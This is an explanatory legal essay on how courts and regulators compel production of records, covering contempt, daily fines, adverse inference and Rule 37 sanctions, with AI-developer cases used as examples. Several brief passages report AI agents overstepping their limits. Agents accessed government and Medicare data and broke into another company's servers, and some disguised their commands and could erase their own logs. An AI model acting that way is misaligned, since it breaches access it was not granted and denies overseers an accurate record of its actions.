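The judge held Rylander in contempt and ordered him jailed until he either produced the books or offered evidence that he could not. The Supreme Court upheld this. It accepted that civil contempt should not continue once compliance is impossible, but held that a party who claims impossibility has to produce evidence of it. Rylander's sworn denial did not count, because he had refused to be questioned about it. His right to silence meant he did not have to answer, but it was not a substitute for evidence. He also could not argue that he had lacked the books when the judge ordered him to produce them, since he should have raised that at the time.

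Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, objecting that the trial judge had never found that Rylander still had the books. The majority was willing to infer it, because Rylander had the books at the time of the order and nothing suggested that he had since lost them. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, later applied the same rule to Chabot, who had produced no documents in response to a similar order.

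So for Corvane, a sworn statement that the transcripts no longer exist would not be enough unless the officer who signed it also answered questions about it.

### Why regulators have to go to court first

The FTC needs a court to enforce its demands, so ignoring one is not contempt. The same is true of the IRS, under a statute quoted in a U.S. Department of Justice filing in Rylander's case. The recipient can be held in contempt only if the agency wins an enforcement order and the recipient disobeys it.

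With this extra step, a neutral judge checks the demand before anyone is penalized for ignoring it. It also gives the recipient time. Rylander did not face a contempt order until 21 months after the IRS summons. A large company cannot hide from process servers as he did, but it can file objections and appeals.

Suppose the FTC wanted Corvane's transcripts and Corvane expected them to lead to a $40 million payment. At 5% interest, delaying that payment for 21 months would be worth about $3.5 million, probably more than the lawyers would cost, and Corvane would owe no contempt fine for those months. The delay could be worth much more if Corvane was about to release a new model or raise money from investors.

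### Twitter's $350,000 fine

A search warrant is already a court order, so prosecutors who use one do not have this problem. In January 2023 Special Counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account as part of his investigation into attempts to interfere with the transfer of power after the 2020 presidential election. A separate order barred Twitter from telling anyone about the warrant. Prosecutors served both on 19 January, and Twitter had until 27 January to produce the data.

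According to the D.C. Circuit, Twitter told the government on 1 February that it would not comply with the warrant until a court had ruled on the secrecy order, which it considered a violation of its free speech. It did not dispute that the warrant was valid. At a hearing on 7 February, the district judge refused to wait. She treated the warrant and the secrecy order as separate, and worried that any provider could otherwise delay an investigation by challenging a secrecy order.

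The judge found Twitter in contempt but let it avoid any penalty if it produced the data by 5 p.m. that day. Twitter's lawyer said she believed the company was prepared to do so. If it failed, it would owe $50,000 for the first day, and the amount would double each day after that. Prosecutors had proposed this formula, and the judge adopted it without objection from Twitter after noting that the company had recently sold for more than $40 billion.

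Twitter delivered some records on time and more in the early hours of 9 February. At another hearing that day, it raised several questions about the warrant for the first time. It finished delivering the records at 8:06 p.m., 51 hours late. The judge counted a new day from each midnight, so the delay counted as three days and Twitter owed $50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000 = $350,000.

The appeals court upheld the fine in July 2023. It rejected Twitter's claim of good faith because the company had held the warrant since 19 January and could have asked its questions then. The judges were more troubled by the formula, writing that a doubling fine "generally would be improper without an upper limit". They accepted this one because Twitter had never objected to it, had promised to comply within hours and owed a reasonable sum for a company of its size. Twitter, by then renamed X Corp., asked the Supreme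 Court to review the case (X Corp., 2024), and the Court declined in October 2024.

Twitter's lawyers pointed out on appeal that after about a month the fine would have exceeded the world's gross domestic product. They were right, as the arithmetic shows:

| Days late | Fine for that day if it doubles | Total if it doubles | Total at a flat $50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $200,000 | $350,000 | $150,000 |
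| 10 | $25.6 million | $51.15 million | $500,000 |
| 20 | $26.2 billion | $52.4 billion | $1 million |
| 31 | $53.7 trillion | $107.4 trillion | $1.55 million |

The doubling fine and the flat fine are close for the first few days, and Twitter complied within that time. By day 20, the doubling fine would have exceeded the company's sale price, while the flat fine would have been trivial.

Flat fines are more common. The D.C. Circuit cited fines of $50,000 a day against banks with billions of dollars and $25,000 a day against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Fines of this size would put little pressure on a leading AI developer. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its own data for possible incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Corvane is much smaller, but it could withhold the transcripts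 for 800 days before a flat fine of $50,000 a day added up to the $40 million that Pellworth is claiming.

A judge can put serious pressure on a company without letting a fine double indefinitely. If Corvane's fine started at $50,000 and doubled daily up to a cap of $1 million a day, the company would owe $6.55 million after 10 days and more than $40 million after 44. A capped schedule would also be much easier to defend on appeal, and a developer that had read the Twitter decision would surely object to one without a cap.

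### Periodic penalty payments in the European Union

In competition cases, the European Commission can set a daily fine itself. It first adopts a formal decision requiring the information by a set date. The company then risks a periodic penalty payment for each day it is late, up to 5% of its average daily turnover in the previous business year. If Corvane's turnover was spread evenly over the year, its maximum would be about $274,000 a day. At that rate, the total would reach $40 million after 146 days.

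The Commission used this power against Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, in 2017. It suspected Qualcomm of having sold chips at predatory prices to force out Icera, a British competitor. The Commission asked Qualcomm for more information on 30 January and, when Qualcomm didn't reply, adopted a formal decision on 31 March, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court*. Qualcomm had to answer most of the questions by 12 May and the rest by 26 May, or face a penalty of €580,000 a day.

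Qualcomm challenged the decision in the EU's General Court and asked it to suspend the penalty in the meantime. IndustryWeek's *Qualcomm Loses Bid to Stall $664,000 Daily Fines in EU Battle* reports the company's claim that collecting the information would cost at least €3 million and take 50 staff and 16 outside advisers thousands of hours. Some finance staff would have to go through at least 120 boxes in a warehouse. The court refused to suspend the penalty, and Qualcomm supplied the information to avoid paying it, according to NDTV's *Qualcomm loses court bid against EU antitrust regulators demand for data*. The company lost the main challenge in 2019 and an appeal in 2021.

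Qualcomm estimated that complying would cost €3 million, an amount the penalty would have exceeded on the sixth day. The daily fine could have started 102 days after the first request, whereas it took 21 months to hold Rylander in contempt. The Commission could act faster largely because it did not need a judge's permission and Qualcomm's court challenge did not pause the process.

However, Qualcomm was comparing the penalty with the cost of searching its files. A company that expects its files to prove the case against it has much more reason to hold out. Microsoft was slow to comply with a Commission order to give competitors technical documentation for making their products work with Windows. In 2006 the Commission fined it €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, because the documentation was still incomplete and inaccurate.

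These payments belong to competition law, and the Commission cannot simply carry them over to the AI Act, which has its own penalty rules.

### Contempt in English courts

English law treats contempt more like a crime, even when the purpose is to obtain documents. The party alleging contempt must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The disclosure order should normally carry a penal notice, which warns that disobedience can lead to prison, a fine or the seizure of assets. The High Court can fine a company with no fixed maximum. It can also imprison a director for up to two years if they were responsible for the breach.

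An English court must fix the length of a prison sentence at the start, so it cannot hold someone until they comply, as an American judge can. A prisoner who complies can, however, ask for early release. English judges also do not ordinarily set fines that grow by the day. Pellworth would find it harder to prove contempt in London than in the United States, but the threat to Corvane's directors might worry the company more than a daily fine would.

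### Contempt of Congress and other parliaments

Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime in the United States, punishable by one month to one year in jail. The House or Senate votes to refer the case to federal prosecutors, who may decline to bring it. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance, and refusing that order is contempt of court. Each chamber can in theory detain people itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

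These penalties don't apply to a voluntary request such as Senator Hawley's letter to OpenAI, and Reuters mentioned no subpoena in its report on the letter. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity, according to MeriTalk. Representative Greg Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access" were no substitute for making the records public, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI could ignore both complaints without being in contempt of Congress.

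Australian legislators also began with requests after OpenAI's agents accessed government websites, including one belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026) reported that a Senate inquiry wrote to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking them to attend a hearing. Stan's *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that neither planned to attend, though Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a separate hearing of a joint parliamentary committee on 6 October, where he apologised. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

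The Australian parliament can summon witnesses, but it has little power over an executive who stays in California. Even within Australia, either house can fine a company at most A$25,000 for contempt.

Britain's House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, but one of its committees showed in 2018 that a parliament can obtain records from someone who is in the country. Ted Kramer, the head of an American app company, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that his company had obtained through a California lawsuit. The committee forced him to hand them over. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined the same committee's invitations and was not penalized.

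### Contempt findings against AI developers

There appears to be no public report of a court holding an AI developer in contempt for withholding training records, output logs or incident records. Such a ruling may still exist, because courts can keep them secret. The public did not learn that Twitter had been held in contempt until August 2023, six months after the judge's first finding. Twitter is the closest precedent because it now belongs to the same group as xAI, but the case concerned a social network withholding a user's account data.

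In July 2026 the New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers asked a federal judge to penalise OpenAI for "discovery misconduct". O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that, according to the publishers, an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims about the evidence. The publishers' lawyer accused OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years whether it could search its training datasets and logs for copyrighted material.

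OpenAI denied this and also denied breaching a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions could have barred it from relying on the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which would have affected what it could argue at trial. Such a penalty makes more sense than a daily fine if, as the publishers allege, OpenAI has destroyed some of the evidence.

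### Deleted and hidden records

A judge can no longer use civil contempt to make Corvane produce the transcripts if Corvane proves that automatic deletion erased them and that no copy survives. If Corvane had deleted them in breach of a court order, the judge could still order it to compensate Pellworth for the harm.

Criminal contempt can punish an irreversible deletion. A good-faith inability to comply is a complete defence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, an archived guide for prosecutors. A company that wiped its records to defeat a court order could hardly claim good faith. But contempt requires an order that was already in force. If Corvane's timer erased the transcripts in early April, before the judge had ordered anything, Corvane would have broken its duty to preserve evidence but would not be in civil or criminal contempt.

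A company can still produce a record it has hidden, but the court has to know the record exists. Suppose Corvane's officer swears that everything is gone while a full copy sits in an engineer's test folder. Pellworth would need a file listing, an email or an engineer willing to talk to convince the judge that the copy exists. If it found such evidence, a daily fine would work again.

Sometimes nobody outside the company knows that an incident occurred. One of OpenAI's models accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Until then, no Australian court or regulator would have known that there were transcripts to ask for. Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according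 to Information Age.

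## Adverse inference from missing records

If a missing record cannot be recovered, a court can still draw an adverse inference, which is the conclusion that the record would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. If Corvane's timer did erase the transcripts, the jury could treat the missing text as bad for Corvane, which could give Pellworth back part of what it lost.

The classic example is an English case, *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to ask what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and handed back the empty setting. When the boy sued, nobody could value the stones because the goldsmith would not produce them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith brought them to court and showed otherwise.

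A goldsmith with poor stones would have produced them, since producing them would have reduced what he owed. His failure to do so was evidence that they were good. But the judge set their value at the maximum, which went further than the evidence did, because most jewels are not of the finest quality. That valuation also ensured that the goldsmith could not gain by hiding them.

American courts have used the same reasoning against their own government. In *Kronisch v. United States* (1998), an American artist, Stanley Glickman, claimed that Sidney Gottlieb, an officer of the Central Intelligence Agency, had put LSD in his drink in Paris in 1952. In 1973, Gottlieb had destroyed the agency's files on its drug experiments. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a jury could count the destruction in Glickman's favour. He still needed some other evidence supporting his claim, but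 the court did not require much, because a strict requirement would have rewarded the destruction.

### How much a missing record proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a record's absence should change a judge's mind. The judge starts with the odds that the record was damaging, based on all the other evidence. She then multiplies them by a ratio: the chance that the record would be missing if it were damaging, divided by the chance that it would be missing if it were harmless. With D for damaging, H for harmless and M for missing:

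P(D | M) / P(H | M) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(M | D) / P(M | H)]

Suppose the judge puts the odds at 1 to 1 that the messages Corvane's staff exchanged on 4 March show that the staff knew the agent was inside another company's servers.

Now suppose Corvane still has every staff message from February to April except those from that afternoon. The judge estimates that a company would lose exactly those messages 40% of the time if they were damaging, but only 2% of the time, by accident, if they were harmless. The first figure is 20 times the second, so the odds that the messages were damaging rise to 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

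If a timer erased all of the company's messages after 30 days, their loss is very weak evidence that they were damaging. The judge might estimate that the messages would be gone 95% of the time if they were damaging and 90% of the time if they were harmless. The small difference allows for the chance that someone noticed the timer and was glad to leave it running. The probability that the messages were damaging rises only from 50% to 51%.

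Many real losses fall between these cases, such as when a timer erases messages unless an employee chooses to save them. The table gives invented figures for all three.

| How the messages were lost | Chance of loss if damaging | Chance of loss if harmless | Ratio | Probability damaging, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted one afternoon's messages | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% | 69% |
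| The timer ran and staff chose what to save | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| The timer erased everything | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 10% |

The last column shows why courts want some other evidence before drawing an adverse inference. If there was little reason to think the deleted messages were damaging, there is still a fair chance that they were not, even if the deletion was suspicious.

A company may also have deleted messages because it feared something else in them. If Corvane's engineers had insulted a customer in the messages, they might have wanted them deleted regardless of what the messages said about Pellworth. Suppose this raises the chance of losing messages that are harmless to the case from 2% to 10%. The ratio for the selective deletion then falls from 20 to 4, and the probability falls from 95% to 80%.

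Finally, an inference about a missing record does not decide the lawsuit. If the jury believes the staff knew about the intrusion on 4 March, it has a reason to find Corvane careless, but Pellworth still has to prove its $40 million loss.

### What a judge can tell the jury

A judge can tell jurors that they may infer the missing messages were unfavorable to Corvane. Jurors can refuse to draw this inference if they believe Corvane's explanation, and if they do draw it, they decide how much weight to give it.

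If the judge makes the inference mandatory, jurors must treat the messages as unfavorable even if they find this implausible. They may still find for Corvane on the rest of the evidence.

Unlike an inference, a presumption puts a burden on the other side. The judge treats the messages as unfavorable until Corvane offers evidence that they were not, such as testimony from the person who received them. The goldsmith in *Armory* faced a presumption of this sort, since he could have ended it by producing the stones. Legislatures can also create presumptions, including ones that do not depend on misconduct.

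American judges often use these words loosely. Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic records, lets a judge instruct jurors that they "may or must presume" that a record was unfavorable. Corvane's lawyers can argue that the messages were harmless only if the judge chooses "may."

### Rule 37(e) step by step

The judge first asks whether the company had a duty to preserve the record. Corvane had one from 25 March at the latest.

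The company must also have lost the record because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If a ransomware attack wiped transcripts that Corvane had copied and stored sensibly, the judge could not impose a sanction under this rule. Leaving the 30-day timer on after reading Pellworth's letter would be a clear failure to take reasonable steps.

The record must also be impossible to restore or replace through further discovery. If a full copy turns up in an engineer's test folder, Corvane has not lost the transcripts. The judge would then have to use other rules to address the delay and any false statement.

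If the case passes these tests, the judge asks whether the loss harmed the other side. If it did, she may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Examples from the committee that drafted the rule, quoted in the law firm Sidley's account of a 2023 case, include barring the party that lost the information from presenting certain evidence and letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge might, for instance, bar Corvane's engineer from testifying that the transcripts would have shown a harmless malfunction.

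The judge may impose the most severe measures only after finding that the company "acted with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the information's use in the litigation. The judge may then presume that the record was unfavorable, instruct the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment. The judge does not have to make a separate finding of harm. In *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025), the Eastern District of New York treated intent as a question to consider "regardless of prejudice".

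### Why carelessness is no longer enough

Before 2015, a careless company could face an adverse inference in New York's federal courts. In the leading case, *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), the Second Circuit accepted negligence as a sufficiently blameworthy state of mind. The court reasoned that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*.

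This argument was more about fairness than about what the missing record probably contained. When the committee rewrote Rule 37(e) in 2015, it rejected *Residential Funding* on the record's probable contents. It reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably feared it, but people who lose it through carelessness, even gross carelessness, may not have known or cared what was in it. The figures for the timer that erased everything support this reasoning.

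Some decisions continued to use the old standard for electronic records. The Second Circuit corrected this in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a case about a missing police video. Richard Hoffer said that officers in Yonkers, New York, had used a taser on him twice in 2016 while he lay face down. Officer Goff testified that he had fired the taser from about ten feet away, then pressed it against Hoffer's back when Hoffer seemed about to flee. Each use should have produced a video, but Goff said the first video "had somehow been overwritten".

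Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she saw another officer at the station holding a USB drive and heard her tell Goff that it showed everything the police did and nothing that Hoffer did. The trial judge refused Hoffer's request for an adverse inference instruction because he was not convinced that the first video had existed or that anyone had meant to destroy it. The taser's log showed only one use during the arrest, but the officers had testified to two, which would have been unlikely if they were hiding one of those uses. Hoffer's lawyer could still mention the missing video in her closing argument. The jury found for the officers.

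The Second Circuit upheld the refusal. It ruled that a judge can impose the severe measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and that negligence or knowledge is not enough. At least six other federal appeals courts require the same. Hoffer needed to prove intent only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not. Some trial judges had been demanding clear and convincing proof, which the appeals court thought too strict, partly because intent is already hard to prove and usually depends on circumstantial evidence. The court also held that the judge can decide intent without leaving it to the jury.

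*Residential Funding* still applies to records that are not electronic. In 2025 a U.S. District Court applied its negligence standard to defendants who destroyed their handwritten cannabis sales records daily. A developer could therefore face a harsher rule for losing an engineer's paper notebook than for losing large numbers of electronic agent transcripts.

### The intent requirement and automatic deletion

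The committee was right that a careless loss is weak evidence of what was in the record. There are also practical reasons to require intent. A large developer runs deletion timers on dozens of systems and will probably lose something relevant in any big lawsuit. If carelessness were enough, its opponents could search for these gaps and ask for an adverse-inference instruction that might decide the case. Developers would then keep everything, despite the cost and the privacy problems.

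Automatic deletion makes intent very hard to prove. Someone at Corvane set the 30-day timer long before Pellworth had a claim, probably to save money. Once the letter arrived, the transcripts would disappear without anyone deleting them if the legal department was slow to act. Corvane's managers might have known this without intending to hurt Pellworth's case, and since *Hoffer*, knowledge alone does not justify an adverse inference.

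A developer could also shorten its deletion timers after each embarrassing lawsuit, so that a few days' delay in preserving records would be enough to lose the evidence. Each loss would look careless, even though the losses consistently favoured the developer. Proof of its managers' intent would mostly be in the developer's own files, some of them privileged.

The old fairness argument is stronger here than the committee allowed. Corvane could have stopped the timer in minutes, while Pellworth could only send a letter. If one of them has to bear the harm from the loss, it should be Corvane. A judge can use the milder measures under Rule 37(e) to shift some of that harm without assuming that a careless company was guilty. But the judge may decide to do little, and jurors who are told that a record is missing still won't know what it would have shown.

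An agent could also erase its own transcript. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident disguised the commands they ran. Rule 37(e) concerns the intent of a party to the lawsuit, and an AI agent is neither a party nor an employee. A court would probably look instead at what the developer's staff did once they had reason to suspect tampering. If they left the agent with permission to delete its logs, they might have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, but that alone would not prove intent.

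### Google's disappearing chats

Courts can find that automatic deletion was intentional when people choose which messages are deleted. Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over its control of the Android app store. Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on a history setting. Google automatically kept the emails of employees involved in the lawsuit, but it largely left them to decide which chats to keep, telling them to turn on history if they discussed something relevant.

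Judge James Donato held a hearing on this in January 2023. He learned that Google could have turned on chat history for all of these employees centrally and had not checked whether they were saving the right messages. Some employees had asked to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects. In March, he found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation.

The loss was informative because employees chose which chats to keep. If a 24-hour timer had erased every chat, Donato could have inferred little about their contents. When employees switch the history off because a subject is sensitive, the missing messages are more likely to be damaging than the ones that survive. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, later treated this kind of evidence as proof of intent in *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024). It told judges to consider when a party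 deleted records and whether it selectively kept others.

At the trial in late 2023, Donato told jurors that they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavorable to Google. He could have required them to draw that inference or entered a default judgment. The jury deliberated for less than four hours and found for Epic on every claim, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025. Nobody can say how much the instruction contributed, because Epic's evidence also included many surviving documents and Google's own agreements with phone makers and app developers.

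Judge Amit Mehta reached a different result on much the same facts in a separate case, brought by the federal government and several states. In August 2024 he found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. The government had asked him to draw adverse inferences from the missing chats. Mehta criticised Google for leaving preservation to its employees but declined to impose a sanction, because doing so would not have changed his conclusions. An adverse inference is most useful when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

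A developer facing a lawsuit over an AI agent should centrally suspend automatic deletion of the agent's records. If it asks engineers to save whichever transcripts they think matter, the people with the most to fear from the evidence will decide what is kept.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

Some of the authors suing OpenAI want the company held responsible for deleting data before they sued. OpenAI trained early models on two collections called Books1 and Books2. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, gave their sizes but did not say where the books came from. In a December 2025 brief, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the authors say OpenAI downloaded them from Library Genesis, a pirate library known as LibGen, and called them "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" internally. OpenAI deleted both collections in the summer of 2022, along with everything else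 it had taken from the site, and told the authors in March 2024.

OpenAI (2025) disputes what the deletion means. In a letter to the judge, the company wrote that GPT-3.5, released in 2022, was the last model it had trained on LibGen books, and that it had removed the datasets in July 2022. Authors first sued the company about a year later.

OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because of "non-use". It then backtracked and said that all of its reasons were privileged, according to Hershberger (2025) in *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* reports that the authors suing OpenAI responded that it had given up its right to keep its other reasons secret by disclosing one.

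On 24 November 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its written communications with in-house lawyers about why it deleted the datasets, as well as internal references to LibGen that it had withheld or blacked out. She had already ordered the company to produce many of its internal messages about the datasets. She wrote that OpenAI's position on privilege had "shifted several times", ArcaMax reports.

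These messages could decide whether the authors get an adverse inference. The authors must first show that OpenAI had a duty to preserve the data in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. According to their brief, OpenAI consulted its outside litigation lawyers before the deletion. That suggests someone had lawsuits in mind, but companies also ask such lawyers for advice when no particular lawsuit is likely.

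The plaintiffs would also have to show that nothing can replace the datasets. A new download from LibGen would not prove which titles OpenAI copied, because the site's contents change, but a surviving list of the files might.

The evidence on intent is mixed. OpenAI says that these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted, which Wang also noted. If it had deleted them only because they were unused, it would probably have deleted other unused datasets too. This looks more like the selective deletion in the Bayesian example than automatic deletion on a schedule. But OpenAI could have deleted the pirated books because keeping them might itself have been illegal, not to hide them from a court. A company with that motive could have given a sealed copy to its lawyers. The messages might show whether OpenAI considered doing so.

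An adverse inference would help the authors prove which books the datasets contained. They do not need a jury to infer that OpenAI trained models on LibGen books, because OpenAI already accepts this in its letter. The reasons for the deletion could also affect damages, because American copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, five times the usual maximum.

The dispute may never reach a jury. Yvette Joy Liebesman, a law professor at Saint Louis University, told Bloomberg Government that evidence of wilfulness or spoliation would give the authors a "bigger bargaining chip" in settlement talks.

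The authors intend to file a separate spoliation motion over the deletion before either side asks for judgment without a trial, according to a footnote in the news publishers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed on 9 July. The publishers' own motion relies partly on Rule 37(e), but it concerns ChatGPT's output logs rather than the books.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

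A withheld record can influence a jury even when it turns up before trial and the judge gives no adverse inference instruction. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle and then a young couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

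The car's computer compiled a "snapshot" of the crash, which Tesla could use to make a video of what Autopilot had detected and done. According to Electrek, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024, it told the court it had no more log data to produce. That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that Tesla had received it after the crash.

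The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. She refused both in April 2025, in the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the data wilfully, and the plaintiffs had it three months before trial. She called Tesla's failure to disclose the data negligent and ordered the company to pay the resulting lawyers' and experts' fees.

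Bloom used Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of discovery orders, rather than Rule 37(e). The experts had recovered the data, so Tesla had not lost it. They could recover it only because the police had kept the car's computers. Pellworth has no second source for Corvane's transcripts.

The jury nevertheless heard a great deal about the missing snapshot. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to testify about how it handled the data. Bloom ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish a defendant. But she let the plaintiffs' lawyers use the reasoning of *Armory* in closing, when they argued that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects.

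In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, although it found McGee mainly responsible for the crash. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' main expert told the press that jurors had understood the punitive damages to be for covering up data. She was not a juror and had helped the plaintiffs, so her remark is weak evidence of what the jury thought. If she was right, the jury punished Tesla for conduct that the judge had told the lawyers it could not be punished for, and that the judge had already found to be careless rather than deliberate.

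Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida. The appeal was still pending in July, when *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced the Washington Legal Foundation's brief supporting the company. If Tesla wins a new trial because of the data evidence, plaintiffs will find it harder to tell juries about records that a company produced late through carelessness. If it loses, a developer that mislays an incident record will have to consider how jurors might react as well as what the judge might order.

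## Court-imposed findings, barred arguments and default judgment

Judge Bloom could have penalized Tesla for the missing crash data by ruling that Autopilot was defective, but she refused. When a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge treat a disputed fact as proved against that party at trial.

Jurors have to accept a fact the judge has already decided, unlike a permitted adverse inference. Rule 37(b) applies even if a company still has the record and refuses to produce it. That makes the rule useful against Corvane if the 60 transcripts are still in storage and the company would rather pay contempt fines than let Pellworth read them.

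### The ladder in Rule 37(b)

The rule's sanctions range from paying the other side's costs to losing the case. If Corvane misses the 1 June deadline, the judge must order Corvane, its lawyers or both to pay the reasonable expenses that the failure caused, unless they had substantial justification or an award would be unjust.

The judge can also treat a fact as established. She might rule that Corvane's staff knew on 4 March that the agent was inside another company's servers. Pellworth would no longer have to prove this, and Corvane could not dispute it.

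A less severe sanction is to presume a fact against the company but let it try to disprove that fact. In May 2026 a Delaware state court found that the controlling shareholder and senior officers of World Wrestling Entertainment had recklessly destroyed messages on the app Signal that lawyers had told them to keep. The judge presumed a short list of facts about the company's merger to be true unless the defendants disproved them by clear and convincing evidence, as A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Imposes Sanctions For Spoliation Of Signal Messages* (2026) explains.

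Preclusion bars a party from using certain evidence or making a certain argument. It only works if the party needs that evidence or argument. Barring Corvane from using transcripts that it is trying to hide would not hurt it, but barring it from arguing that its staff knew nothing could lose it the case. If Corvane had handed over the 45 least embarrassing transcripts, the judge could also stop it from relying on those.

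A 2019 New York case shows where barring evidence makes sense. Russian broadcasters were suing over pirated streams of their channels. Their evidence included a recording of internet traffic from a set-top box, which they withheld for more than two years despite several court orders. The judge then barred them from using the recording or a paralegal's affidavit about the stream.

As a more severe sanction, the judge can strike all or part of a party's pleadings, the documents that set out its claims and defences. If Corvane had pleaded that nobody could have foreseen the agent's escape, it would lose that defence if the judge struck that part. The judge can also pause the lawsuit until the party obeys, though a defendant that wants delay would welcome that.

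The last step is default judgment, in which the defendant loses without a trial on the merits. The plaintiff normally still has to prove the amount of its loss. In 2021 a Connecticut judge, acting under similar state rules, entered a default against Alex Jones, a broadcaster who had called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. Jones had failed to hand over financial and web-traffic records. In 2022 a jury decided only how much he owed, and awarded $965 million.

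A judge does not have to try each sanction in turn, but appeals courts expect the judge to explain why a milder one would not have worked. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, considers why the party disobeyed, whether lesser sanctions would be effective, how long the disobedience lasted and whether the party had been warned.

A sanction that only bars evidence can end a claim. In 1979 the Second Circuit upheld an order that ended a New York cinema's claim for damages in an antitrust case by barring it from offering evidence of those damages. The cinema had repeatedly failed to answer questions about them.

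### Constitutional limits on taking away a defence

The US Constitution's due process guarantee stops a court from depriving someone of property without giving them a chance to be heard. In *Hovey v. Elliott* (1897), a court in Washington, D.C., had ordered the defendants to deposit about $49,000 with it. They refused, so the court threw out their answer to the lawsuit and ruled against them. The Supreme Court held that a court could not take away the right to a defence simply to punish contempt.

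Twelve years later, in *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas*, the Court allowed what looked like the same thing. Arkansas had accused a meat-packing company of breaking the state's antitrust law. When the company refused a state court's order to produce officers and documents, the court struck its answer and entered a default judgment. The Supreme Court said that a company that withholds evidence about its own defence gives the court reason to presume that the defence has no merit, so the default was not mere punishment.

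The distinction is reasonable. Whether someone deposits $49,000 has little to do with whether they owe it, but a company with a good defence would usually want the court to see the evidence for it. The same reasoning let the jury in *Armory* assume that the missing jewel was of the best quality.

The reasoning does not hold if the company cannot obey the order. *Hammond* made an exception for genuine inability, and the Court applied the same idea in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company was suing to recover property that the American government had seized during the Second World War, and Swiss law stopped it from producing some bank records. The Court overturned the dismissal of its case because the company had failed to produce them through inability, not through wilfulness, bad faith or other fault.

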